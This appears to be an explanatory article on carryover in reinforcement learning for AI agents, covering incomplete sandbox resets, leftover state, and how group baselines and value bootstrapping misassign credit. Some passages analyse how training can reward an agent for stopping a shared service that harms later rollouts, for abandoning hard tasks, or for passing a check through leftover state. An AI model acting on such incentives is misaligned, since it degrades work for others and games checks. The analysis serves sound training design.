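# Carryover between training episodes: how incomplete resets misassign credit, and how to detect and bound it

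## Episodes, resets and credit

Carryover, in reinforcement learning, is the effect of an earlier training episode on the outcome of a later one. It happens when a reset, which should return the environment to its starting state, leaves something behind, such as a file, a running program, a database record or a sent message. The later episode's score then depends partly on the earlier episode, but the learning algorithm works from the later episode's record, so it can strengthen or weaken the wrong behaviour. Much of the vocabulary comes from medical statistics, where the same problem arises when one patient receives two drugs in turn.

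### Episodes and starting states

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent observes all or part of the environment's state and picks an action. A number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When the agent is built on a language model, the model is the policy, and training changes its parameters to increase the expected reward.

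An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end where it receives a score. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. After each episode, the task resets to either a standard starting state or a random draw from a standard distribution of starting states, and "the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended".

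Carryover breaks that independence. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) includes the starting-state distribution in the formal definition of a task, along with the states, actions, rewards and the rule for moving from one state to the next. Castro's main example is a set of Atari games. The console is deterministic, so researchers usually make the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each episode. Each reset then draws a fresh starting state from the resulting distribution.

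In software, a reset is a single function call. Gymnasium, a library of training environments, defines it as a return to an initial internal state. An emulated game has a small state that a program can restore completely. But when an agent has been running commands on a computer for an hour, how fully the call resets the computer depends on the cleaning procedure used.

The training of coding agents illustrates the difference. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains them. Each task includes a report of a software problem, a code repository at a fixed version, a set of tests, and an image, which is a stored copy of the system with the software the task needs. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that runs its commands. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them in a separate sandbox made from the same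 image, and runs the tests there to obtain the reward. The record of the episode, called a rollout, becomes training data.

Now suppose that, to save resources, one sandbox serves many tasks in turn and also runs their tests. Between tasks, a script runs `git reset` and `git clean`, which restore the repository's tracked files and delete untracked ones. During one episode, the agent installs a package in a system directory outside the repository, so the script doesn't remove it. In the next episode, the agent writes code that needs the package and passes the tests without installing it. The same code would have failed in a sandbox built from the stored image.

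The package is leftover state, meaning something an earlier episode changed and the reset did not undo. Its effect on the later episode's score is carryover. Leftover state does not always cause carryover. For example, a stray log file that no later command reads does not affect the score.

A hard reset, which rebuilds the sandbox from the stored image instead of cleaning up the used one, would have removed the package, but it takes longer. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on cloud-hosted Android phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. The system therefore only returns the phone to its home screen after each episode and performs a hard reset periodically.

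### From reward to credit

Credit assignment means deciding which actions a reward should strengthen or weaken. Coding tasks usually have only one reward, which comes at the end, after a great many actions. The credit-assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per task.

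Policy-gradient methods handle this statistically. The trainer runs the policy several times and compares each score with what it would have expected. If a rollout did better than expected, the update makes all the actions in it more probable; if it did worse, less probable. Helpful actions turn up more often in the better rollouts, so over many rollouts the adjustments accumulate in their favour. For G rollouts of the same task, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the estimated direction of improvement is

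$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\,(r_i-\bar r)\,\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ takes action a in state s. The ∇ term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and the inner sum runs over every step t of rollout i. The bracketed term is the advantage, the rollout's reward minus a baseline. In this version the baseline is r̄, the mean reward of the G rollouts, called a group baseline.

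*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this form from the general theorem and explains why subtracting a baseline is legitimate. The probabilities of all possible actions in a state add up to one, so subtracting the same amount from every action's reward doesn't change the average gradient. The baseline can therefore be any function of the state alone, and a well-chosen one, such as the expected reward from that state, makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

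Older methods train a second network to predict this expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which instead averages the rewards of several answers to the same question (64 in that paper). The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that this division biases the estimate, and that subtracting the mean reward of the other rollouts, without dividing, gives an unbiased one. Including a rollout's own reward in the mean only multiplies the estimate by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group.

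Suppose eight rollouts of one coding task are each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two pass, the baseline is 0.25. Without the division, each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, and the eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

Mishra and colleagues prove that when the only reward comes at the end of a rollout, every token in it receives the same advantage, including filler. Zhang describes the converse case, in which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the wrong tool call that came before them, at turn 3. Much of this noise averages out over enough rollouts from the same starting conditions.

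The rollouts in a group must share a starting state because the group mean estimates the expected reward from that state. Some systems enforce this directly. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes runtimes that save one prepared environment and restore it for each rollout. If one of the eight sandboxes still holds a package from an earlier task, the group no longer shares a starting state, and an undeserved pass in that sandbox raises the mean and lowers the advantages of the other seven rollouts.

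### Where state survives a reset

Installed packages are one case among many. *Returning to Development States* (2026) notes that a coding agent may also fill databases, change configuration and start services, while a git diff captures only files under version control. State can persist in at least these places:

- Files. Yan and colleagues saw grading runs alter installed packages, home and system directories, environment settings and the time zone, as well as the repository itself. They warn that the two git commands do not restore the whole environment.

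- Background processes. A server that one episode started may still occupy memory or a network port in the next. *DeltaBox* divides a sandbox's state into its filesystem and its process memory, and a git rollback undoes only file edits. Killing leftover processes is harder than it sounds. Yan and colleagues tried their improved cleanup on eight scenarios and it fully cleared seven. In the remaining one, a child process that had moved into its own session survived the reset, and a separate check of the sandbox's state had to find it.

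- Caches. Browsers, web servers and build tools keep copies of earlier results. A stale copy can change what the next episode observes, or merely how fast it runs, which affects the score if the task has a time limit.

- Databases. *WebAnything* (2026), a system for turning websites into practice environments, restores every mutable database from a stored seed before each task and then runs checks specific to the site.

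- External accounts. Beechey and colleagues give the example of social media posts, which nothing on the phone can revert.

- Physical objects. A robot arm that practises picking up and placing parts will find a part where it last dropped it, unless someone puts it back.

- Services shared by many sandboxes. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) sets out a design in which many environments use one running web server, to avoid starting a server for each. Every environment keeps its own database branch, session, cache area and browser profile, so that a product one agent adds to its shopping cart does not appear in another's. Without such separation, state can pass between sandboxes even if the operator rebuilds each of them from its image.

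- The agent's own notes and conversation. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, deliberately ran assistants through up to 20 tasks in one continuous session. In one sequence the agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the home directory, and later tasks reused it along with its hidden limit. Runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, against 86.7% for scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may account for part of the gap.

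Rebuilding a sandbox clears the files, processes, caches and databases inside it, but does not undo changes outside it, such as a published post, a part moved from its tray or data left on a shared server. Published accounts of resets tend to describe state inside the container better than state outside it. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed how agent benchmarks document the separation between runs. It found explicit evidence of separation for some, such as τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that reinitialises its database. For at least one other benchmark, the sources described a container reset but gave no comparable evidence for state outside the container. A statement that an environment "resets between runs" may therefore cover only the state inside the container.

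### What carryover is not

Most research on credit assignment concerns causes and effects within a single episode. If an agent installs a package at turn 3 and the tests pass at turn 60, the algorithm has to connect events 57 turns apart, which is difficult, but both are in the same rollout. With carryover, the installation is in an earlier rollout, so even a method that divided credit perfectly among the later episode's actions would have no action to credit for the package. Zhang defines the credit due to an action as the expected difference in reward between that action and a stated alternative, starting from the same prior state. An experimenter can measure this by restoring the state and trying both, but the restored state has to include whatever earlier episodes left behind.

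Carryover passes through the environment, whereas learning changes the policy itself. In the usual training loop, as *TVCACHE* (2026) describes it, the agent produces many rollouts in parallel, and the trainer uses their rewards to update the agent's parameters. These updates are meant to make later episodes go better. If an engineer loads the updated parameters into a freshly built sandbox, the learning remains but a package left over from an earlier episode does not. Running the old parameters in the used sandbox keeps the package without the learning. In a live training run both kinds of change happen together. At Amazon, for example, the learner updates the model while other rollouts are still in progress, so a rising score alone is not enough to tell which change is responsible. Notes that an agent saves to disk count as leftover state, even though they can look like learning, because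 deleting the file removes them.

The third possible confusion is over the word "contamination", which in machine learning often means that test questions or answers are in the training data. *Tev* (2026) checks for this by searching for 13-token sequences that appear both in the prompts of its 1,170 training environments and in the evaluation tasks. Such overlap can inflate test results, and cleaning the sandbox does not prevent it. Carryover can distort training even if no test question has leaked. A borderline case is when one episode leaves a solution file on disk and a later episode reads it, which counts as carryover because the answer arrived through the environment.

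### Terms from drug trials

Penn State's *Crossover Designs* explains that each patient in a crossover trial receives different treatments in different periods and so serves as their own control. In a teaching example from Utah State University, 13 children use two asthma inhalers, formoterol and salbutamol, seven in one order and six in the other. After each dose, researchers measure how forcefully the child can breathe out.

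Carryover in such a trial is any effect of the earlier inhaler on the measurement taken after the later one. Washout is the gap between periods that lets the earlier effect fade. Penn State's *Disadvantages* mentions a gap of five or more half-lives of the drug; after five, about 3% of the drug remains. A period effect is a change that would have happened whichever inhaler came first, such as all the children breathing more easily in the second period because the pollen count dropped.

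In agent training, the sandbox corresponds to the child, the episode to the period, and the reset to the washout. An outage at an online package registry would be a period effect, since it would lower scores for an afternoon regardless of what ran before. The parallel is weaker for washout, because a drug leaves the body with time, while an installed package stays until something removes it. Penn State describes a medical equivalent, a drug that permanently damages the liver and so changes how the patient responds to every later treatment.

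Penn State adds that in the standard two-period design, carryover biases the comparison between two treatments only when one leaves more behind than the other, which is called differential carryover. If both leave the same residue, it cancels out of the difference between them.

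## How leftover state shifts credit and blame between episodes

In a crossover trial, subtracting one treatment's results from the other's cancels any carryover that is equal for both. A training algorithm similarly subtracts a baseline from each rollout's reward, and the effect of leftover state depends largely on where that baseline comes from. If the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout's own actions, state left by earlier rollouts only adds noise and changes the conditions in which the agent practises. If the baseline includes the rewards of later rollouts in the same sandbox, the algorithm reinforces actions that damage those rollouts.

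### A model of consecutive episodes

Suppose one environment hosts a series of episodes, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let z_k be the leftover state just before episode k, a_k the whole sequence of actions the agent takes in it, and R_k its reward. Then

$$R_k=r(z_k,a_k,\varepsilon_k),\qquad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,a_k,\varepsilon_k)$$

Here ε_k stands for chance events during the episode, such as a slow network, which are independent of earlier episodes. The function r gives the score, and f applies the agent's changes to the environment and then the reset. With a perfect reset, f returns the same clean state whatever the agent did. With the two git commands, f restores the repository but leaves the installed package in place.

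Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, use almost the same model for a different problem, predicting how well a policy will do in a world that past actions have changed. They treat the agent's experience as a sequence of decision problems, each of which depends on the previous one and on what the agent did in it. They call changes that the agent causes active and changes from outside passive. In drug-trial terms, carryover is active and a period effect is passive. They also note that the whole sequence could be described as one very long episode. An effect on a later task is then an ordinary delayed effect. It becomes a special problem because the trainer cuts the sequence into pieces and scores each piece alone.

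Let s_k be the direction in parameter space that makes episode k's actions more likely (the inner sum in the policy-gradient formula given earlier). With a baseline b_k, episode k contributes (R_k − b_k)s_k to the update. Averaged over all the actions the policy might have taken, s_k is zero, so subtracting a baseline adds no bias. This holds for any leftover state and any history, as long as the policy samples its actions afresh.

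### Earlier leftovers add noise and change the starting conditions

Assume that the policy samples the actions of episode k afresh, that the update uses that same policy's probabilities, and that, once z_k is fixed, the baseline does not depend on those actions. Assume also that nobody divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Because s_k averages to zero, the baseline term drops out:

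$$E\big[(R_k-b_k)\,s_k\mid z_k\big]=\nabla_\theta\,E\big[R_k\mid z_k\big]$$

The right-hand side is the correct gradient for an episode that starts from z_k. Averaging it over the leftover states that occur, however they arose, gives the correct gradient for that mixture of starting states, with the mixture held fixed.

The ideas used here are already published, and only their application to leftover state is new. The baseline can depend on more than the state. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that each sample may have a different baseline, as long as that baseline does not depend on the sample itself. A running average of earlier rewards in the same sandbox is therefore a valid baseline, even though the same leftover state influenced those rewards.

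The misassignment can still be large in a single update. Suppose all eight rollouts of a hard task would have failed, contributing nothing to the update, but one passes because an unrelated earlier task left a package behind. With a group baseline, that rollout gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each, so the update reinforces whatever the passing rollout happened to do. In other groups, leftover state helps rollouts that did something else, and over many groups the errors cancel.

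Errors in credit and blame cancel slowly if the leftover state varies a lot between episodes. Suppose a leftover package is present at the start of half of the episodes and raises the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.6. The variance of the reward is then 0.24. The average variance among episodes with the same starting state is 0.20, so the remaining 0.04, a sixth of the total, comes from the difference in starting states and not from the agent's choices.

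Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, gives the lone lucky pass more weight. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that after the division no advantage in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1), and that one abnormal reward affects the advantages of the whole group. In a group of eight with one pass and seven failures, the pass reaches this limit, which is about 2.65. The rollout that passed because of the leftover package therefore gets the largest advantage the method allows.

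The change in starting conditions is harder to fix, because more data does not average it away. Suppose an agent can skip the step of installing a package. When the package is already there, skipping saves time and raises the expected reward by 0.05. When it is missing, skipping lowers the expected reward by 0.5. If 95% of training episodes start with the package in place, and the agent does not check, skipping raises the expected reward by 0.0225 on average. The gradient therefore favours skipping, which is correct for the training sandboxes but wrong for every clean machine on which the agent will later work. Skipping raises the average reward only when more than about 91% of episodes start with the package. An agent that checked first could do well in both cases, but it would rarely get to practise the one where the package is missing.

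*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the group baseline is biased in groups with at least one pass and one failure. This is compatible with the claim that a group baseline is harmless when rollouts are independent, because the baseline is unbiased across all groups, as the paper also states. For example, if a task has a true pass rate of 0.1 and each group has eight rollouts, about 43% of groups fail completely. The mean reward among the rest is about 0.176, so their baseline is too high and correct answers get too little credit.

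The two findings are consistent because a group that fails completely contributes a zero update whether the trainer keeps it or drops it. Dropping it can therefore change the task's weight relative to other tasks, but not the expected direction of that task's update. The proof assumes independent rewards, so it does not cover rollouts that share a sandbox.

### Effects on later episodes earn no credit

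Now suppose that the trainer cares about the total reward over K episodes. An action in episode k can change R_k and every reward after it, so the correct gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\Big]=E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,\big(R_k+R_{k+1}+\dots+R_K\big)\Big]$$

Rewards from earlier episodes do not multiply s_k, because an action cannot change the past. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011) gives the same formula for the steps within an episode. An ordinary episodic trainer keeps only s_k R_k. If its baseline is independent of the episode's actions, the expected update omits the effects of those actions on later episodes. More data makes the estimate more precise but does not restore the missing terms.

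Over a long run, the policy determines which leftover states are common. Changing the policy therefore changes both how well the agent does from a given starting state and how often that state occurs, but the episodic gradient includes only the first effect. Baxter and Bartlett find this flaw in an earlier estimator, which was biased because the long-run distribution of states depends on the policy's parameters.

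They also describe crediting only the last n steps before each reward. This biases the estimate, and as n grows, the bias shrinks but the variance grows without limit. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives rates for a smoother version, in which the credit for an action fades by a factor β at each step. The bias is proportional to τ(1 − β) and the variance to 1/(1 − β)², where τ is the mixing time, roughly how long the system's past state keeps affecting it. Ending all credit at an episode boundary is a similar cutoff. By analogy, it should do little harm when leftovers disappear within an episode or two, and much more when a package stays until the next hard reset.

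Chandak and colleagues describe a robot that can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for 10. Running wears out the motors and slightly reduces the next day's returns from both. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will choose running every day, because running earns more on any given day. If each run cuts all later returns by 5%, then after five days of running, the robot would earn 7.74 by running on the sixth day. That is less than walking earned at the start, but walking would now earn only 6.19. Over 20 days, running every day would earn about 128, compared with 160 for walking every day.

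*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test with the same structure. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1, so always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5. Agents trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, on only the current round's reward almost always learned to defect.

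Krueger and colleagues wanted the learner to defect, since they were testing whether it would ignore opportunities to influence its own future inputs. Adding an outer layer of training that selected among learners sometimes brought cooperation back. Giving no credit for later effects is therefore partly useful, because the agent has no reason to plant helpful files for its successors, but it also has no reason to clean up after itself.

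Learning theory can measure what such a trainer overlooks. Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best single action would have earned. Ordinary regret holds the history fixed at each round when calculating this gap. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) studies losses that depend on the player's whole sequence of past actions, and proposes policy regret, which also lets the history change with the player's actions. In the game above, an agent that always defects has zero ordinary regret, since cooperating in any of its rounds would have earned −1 instead of −0.5, but its policy regret grows by 0.5 every round.

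*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that in some environments, every learning algorithm's policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even when ordinary regret grows more slowly. It adds that if the environment's memory lasts at most m rounds, a learner can keep policy regret low by holding each choice for longer than m rounds. A scheduled hard reset limits how long leftover state lasts inside a sandbox, but not outside it.

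### A group baseline can reward damage

If the baseline is independent of the agent's actions, damage to a later episode does not change the credit given to the actions that caused it. A group-mean baseline can increase that credit when rollouts in the same group share an environment, because damage that lowers another rollout's reward also lowers the mean. This derivation applies the published formula for the group mean to the model above and is not itself a published result.

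Let G rollouts of one task run in turn, with no hard reset between them. The expected contribution of rollout i to the update is

$$E\big[s_i(R_i-\bar R)\big]=\frac{G-1}{G}\,E[s_iR_i]-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j>i}E[s_iR_j]$$

Rewards from rollouts that ran before rollout i drop out, because they were settled before rollout i acted. Rewards from later rollouts would also drop out if the environments were separate, but in a shared environment each one remains, with a weight of −1/(G − 1) relative to rollout i's own reward. A trainer that maximized total reward would give each later reward a weight of +1, and a trainer with an independent baseline gives it 0.

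Take eight rollouts in one sandbox. During one of them, the agent stops a database service that is slowing down its tests and does not start it again. This raises its own expected reward by 0.1. The next rollout loses time finding and restarting the service, which lowers its expected reward by 0.3. The service is then running again, so the other six are unaffected. The group's mean falls by 0.2/8, or 0.025, and every advantage shifts accordingly:

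| Rollout | Change in expected reward | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The one that stops the service | +0.1 | +0.125 |
| The next one | −0.3 | −0.275 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | +0.025 |
| All eight together | −0.2 | 0 |

The algorithm makes the shortcut more likely even though the shortcut leaves the group worse off. Of the 0.125, 0.0875 comes from the rollout's own improvement and 0.0375 from the damage to its neighbour. The shortcut could even lower the rollout's own expected reward by up to 0.043 and still raise its advantage, as long as it lowered the next rollout's expected reward by 0.3. Conversely, a rollout that leaves the sandbox in better order, and so raises the next one's expected reward by 0.3, lowers its own advantage by 0.0375.

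On average, the next rollout's loss of 0.275 does not discourage the shortcut, even if that rollout is just as likely to stop the service. Whether a rollout is harmed by its predecessor's shortcut is settled before it makes its own choice. If the policy takes the shortcut equally often whether or not the previous rollout did, then rollouts with and without the shortcut have the same expected loss from their predecessors, and the loss cancels out when they are compared. If every rollout ends up taking the shortcut and the effects are additive, the first gains 0.1 and the other seven lose 0.2 each, so the group's total expected reward is 1.3 lower than if none had taken it.

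The effect on advantages also depends on a rollout's position in the group. The last rollout has no successor in the group to harm. The first has seven, and if its shortcut lowered the expected reward of each by 0.3, its own advantage would rise by 0.35. When the next episode in the sandbox belongs to a different task with its own baseline, the harm doesn't change the advantage of the rollout that caused it. The harmed rollout's advantage still falls, and the other rollouts in its group gain slightly.

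Leaving a rollout's own reward out of the mean does not help. With eight rollouts, it only multiplies every advantage by 8/7, so 0.125 becomes 0.143. The mean still includes the rewards of the rollouts it affected, so the baseline still depends on that rollout, which a valid baseline must not do.

GRPO divides these figures by the standard deviation, which *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives as √(p̂(1 − p̂)) for pass-or-fail rewards, where p̂ is the group's pass rate. If two of the eight rollouts pass, the divisor is about 0.43, and the three changes become roughly +0.29, −0.64 and +0.06. These values are approximate because the shortcut changes some of the rewards used to compute the divisor.

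Published analyses of group baselines assume that rewards are independent, so they neither derive this effect nor contradict it. Mishra and colleagues prove a similar result, that any two advantages in a group are negatively correlated, with a covariance of −σ²/G, where σ² is the variance of the reward. This correlation comes from subtracting a common mean, and it holds even when no rollout can affect another's environment. The agent can't exploit it in that case because no action in one rollout changes another's reward, whereas in a shared sandbox some actions can.

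The closest published analogue concerns experiments on online marketplaces. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses tests that give a new feature to randomly chosen customers and compare them with the rest. Suppose the feature makes a customer more likely to book a rental home. The booking counts in the feature's favour, but the home is now unavailable to later customers, whether or not they have the feature. In the paper's simplest example, with one home, the usual comparison gives about twice the feature's true effect if the rate of booking a vacant home equals the rate at which guests leave.

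*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), a case study at the video platform Douyin, reports realistic experiments in which the error was at least nine times the true effect. It also gives a simple example in which the whole measured gain came from losses to other users. The comparison in these tests omits the later losses, as an episodic trainer with an independent baseline does, while a group baseline even counts them as gains.

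Many systems give each rollout its own sandbox, which keeps state inside it from carrying over to other rollouts. Rollouts can still share state through the software. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) notes that environments running inside the trainer's own process "can easily become non-isolated" unless someone adds code to manage their state, so it gives each rollout a separate workspace of files.

When rollouts run at the same time on one shared server, each can affect all the others, whereas rollouts run in sequence can affect only later ones. Froger and colleagues' training system deliberately lets state persist between tasks, but it runs eight independent continuations of six tasks each from one saved session. A task can affect later tasks in its own continuation, and the method adds a reward for this, but it can't affect the other seven continuations used in its baseline.

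### Averaging by action can credit the wrong episode

Some methods, including Q-learning in its simplest form, track the average reward that followed each action and choose the action with the highest average. If the agent cannot observe the leftover state, tends to repeat its actions from one episode to the next, and averages rewards over episodes from different stages of training, the average credits the current episode's action with the effect of the previous episode's action.

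The prisoner's dilemma against one's past self makes this easy to calculate. After a cooperative round, defecting earns 0.5 and cooperating 0. After a round of defection, the figures are −0.5 and −1. Imagine 100 rounds in which the agent mostly defects, choosing cooperation 5% of the time, and then 100 rounds with the proportions reversed. The expected averages, ignoring the switch between the two stages, are these:

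| | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly defecting | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Mostly cooperating | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Both stages pooled | −0.405 | −0.095 |

In each stage, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But in the pooled figures, cooperating looks better by 0.31, because nearly all the cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves, and the benefit came from those earlier moves. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

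Krueger and colleagues observed the effect in simulated Q-learning agents that counted only the current reward and chose a random action 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents settled into cooperating most of the time, with the estimated values of the two actions both close to −0.07. In the other runs, they learned to defect. The researchers had given each agent one artificial memory of a bad defection and set the initial state to cooperation. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate and persist (some runs lasted 50,000 steps), but not that it is common.

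Here the misplaced credit happened to favour the action with the better long-run effect, but it could just as easily mislead. If an agent usually checks its work when its own earlier checks have badly cluttered the sandbox, a table of success rates by action will make checking look worse than it is on a clean machine. Chandak and colleagues describe the corresponding error in evaluating a policy from old records. If the robot mostly ran while the records accumulated, the returns from walking decline over time, and a forecast based on them predicts how well walking will work for a robot that keeps running.

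Policy-gradient methods with fresh sampling avoid this problem. Their updates compare each action with what the current policy might have done from the same starting state, so a favourable starting state benefits all the alternatives equally. This protection depends on using the right probabilities, so a trainer loses part of it if it reuses old rollouts without adjusting for how the policy has since changed.

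### Value estimates that cross the boundary

So far the environment has linked the episodes. A programming error in the trainer can link them even when every reset is perfect. It affects methods that train a second network to estimate the expected future reward from each state, called the state's value. Such methods often do not wait for the end of an episode. After each step they move the estimate for the current state towards a target, which they build partly from their own estimate for the next state, a technique known as bootstrapping:

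$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode truly ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, v̂ is the estimated value, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The target is correct only if the software detects when an episode has ended and identifies its last state.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks that have a real deadline from tasks that the trainer interrupts only for convenience. With a real deadline, no reward follows the cutoff, so the agent needs to know how much time is left. One example is a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another, a penalty of 1 per move, and a limit of three steps. An agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away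 to reach, because training had spread each goal's value to squares from which the agent could not get there in time. An agent that knew the remaining time stayed where it was when no goal was within reach.

When an episode is stopped only for convenience, the task would have continued, so the target should include the value of the state in which the episode stopped. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Their method never treats the first state of the next episode as the successor to the last state of the current one.

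If the training software resets the environment at the time limit before reading the "next state", it reads the opening state of a new episode and adds that state's value to the target for the old episode's last action. A missing end-of-episode marker has the same result. In both cases, the last action receives credit for the expected return of an episode it was not part of.

The error also compounds. Suppose episodes last ten steps, the discount factor is 0.99, and the correct value of an opening state averages 0.6. If the learner always adds the discounted value of the next episode's opening state, its estimate for an opening state settles where v = 0.6 + 0.99¹⁰v, which is about 6.3, although no single episode can earn more than 1. On a hard task worth only 0.3, working through all ten steps then appears to be worth about 5.98. Giving up after one step earns nothing but appears to be worth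 about 6.21, because the next episode starts sooner. The agent learns to abandon hard tasks. Rebuilding the sandbox from its image does not help, because the error comes from carrying value across the episode boundary.

This error interacts with imperfect resets. Suppose the opening observation shows that a useful package is already installed, and the value network has learned to predict high returns for such episodes. The faulty target then credits the previous episode for leaving the package there. Without the error, an episode would earn nothing for its effects on later ones, so the error creates an unintended incentive to leave useful state behind.

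Methods that use only the complete reward of each episode do not have this fault. Pardo and colleagues note that REINFORCE does not leak value to squares that are out of reach. The same is true of GRPO when each rollout has one final reward, because GRPO has no value network. For methods with a value network, the example suggests a quick check, which is to compare the estimated value of an opening state with the largest reward a single episode can give. If that maximum is 1, an estimate of 6.3 points to a fault in the trainer, whether or not the sandbox resets fully.

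## The case for a clean environment in every episode

Fixing a missing end-of-episode marker in the trainer's code does not remove state that earlier episodes left in the environment. The most direct remedy is to start every episode in an environment that no earlier episode has touched. Rollouts of a task then differ only through the agent's choices and chance events, and a rollout can no longer gain credit against a group baseline by damaging the environment for later rollouts. The agent also practises from the conditions the task's designer intended.

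Rebuilding from the image also removes leftover state that nobody anticipated, because it replaces everything inside the sandbox. A cleanup script removes only the kinds of state that its writer thought of.

### Comparable rewards

The main argument for clean environments is that a reward is informative only when compared with other rewards. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, points out that the reward comes from running code, so "the learning signal is only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the ..." (the program that scores the result). *PhoneBuddy* (2026), on training agents to use phones, calls for environments that are easy to reset because training needs "reliable, repeatable outcome signals".

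Leftover state can even be enough to earn the reward. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of an attempt as the final state of the environment. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of whether the agent says it booked the flight. If a reservation from an earlier attempt is still there, a check that looks only for the reservation would pass an agent that did nothing.

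Subtler differences between environments also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran the same model on the same command-line tasks, from Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six settings for memory and processor limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, agents solved problems by methods that had not been feasible before, such as installing large packages. Anthropic concludes that agents with different resource budgets "aren't taking the same test". The experiment did not measure carryover, since it involved no leftover state. But a server left running by an earlier episode uses memory, so the next agent in that sandbox has less available than the other agents in its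 group.

### Returning to a point inside an episode

Clean starts make whole rollouts comparable. To compare two possible actions in the middle of an episode, the trainer must restore the environment exactly as it was at that point. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward after taking action a in state s. If the trainer tries action a in state s, but then tries action b in a slightly different state s′, it measures

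$$Q(s,a)-Q(s',b)=\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\big]+\big[Q(s,b)-Q(s',b)\big]$$

The first bracket is the credit due to a over b, and the second is the effect of the imperfect restoration. If a is better by 0.05, but a leftover package in s′ raises the expected reward by 0.4, the measured difference is −0.35. Repeating both trials in the same order makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error. This calculation applies the usual definition of credit to leftover state and is not a published result.

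*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on comparisons of this kind. The model writes its reasoning as a series of separate thoughts. When an attempt fails, the trainer prompts the same model to identify the first wrong thought, cuts the text just before it, and samples four new continuations. It compares these four with one another and updates the model only on the tokens after the cut. The other four samples in the budget of eight are ordinary attempts from the original prompt.

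The theoretical case depends on how rarely a decision matters. Suppose that only a tenth of the states a policy visits offer a clearly better action, and that the trainer can recognise them. Samanta and colleagues prove bounds under which returning only to those states takes a hundredth as many samples per update as returning to random ones, and guarantees about five times as much improvement.

In practice the model has to estimate where it went wrong. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. The method gave the best result on seven benchmarks for the larger model and six for the smaller. On coding problems it reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster. A variant that cut the text at a random thought did about as well as GRPO, so returning to an earlier state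 helps little unless the trainer picks a useful one.

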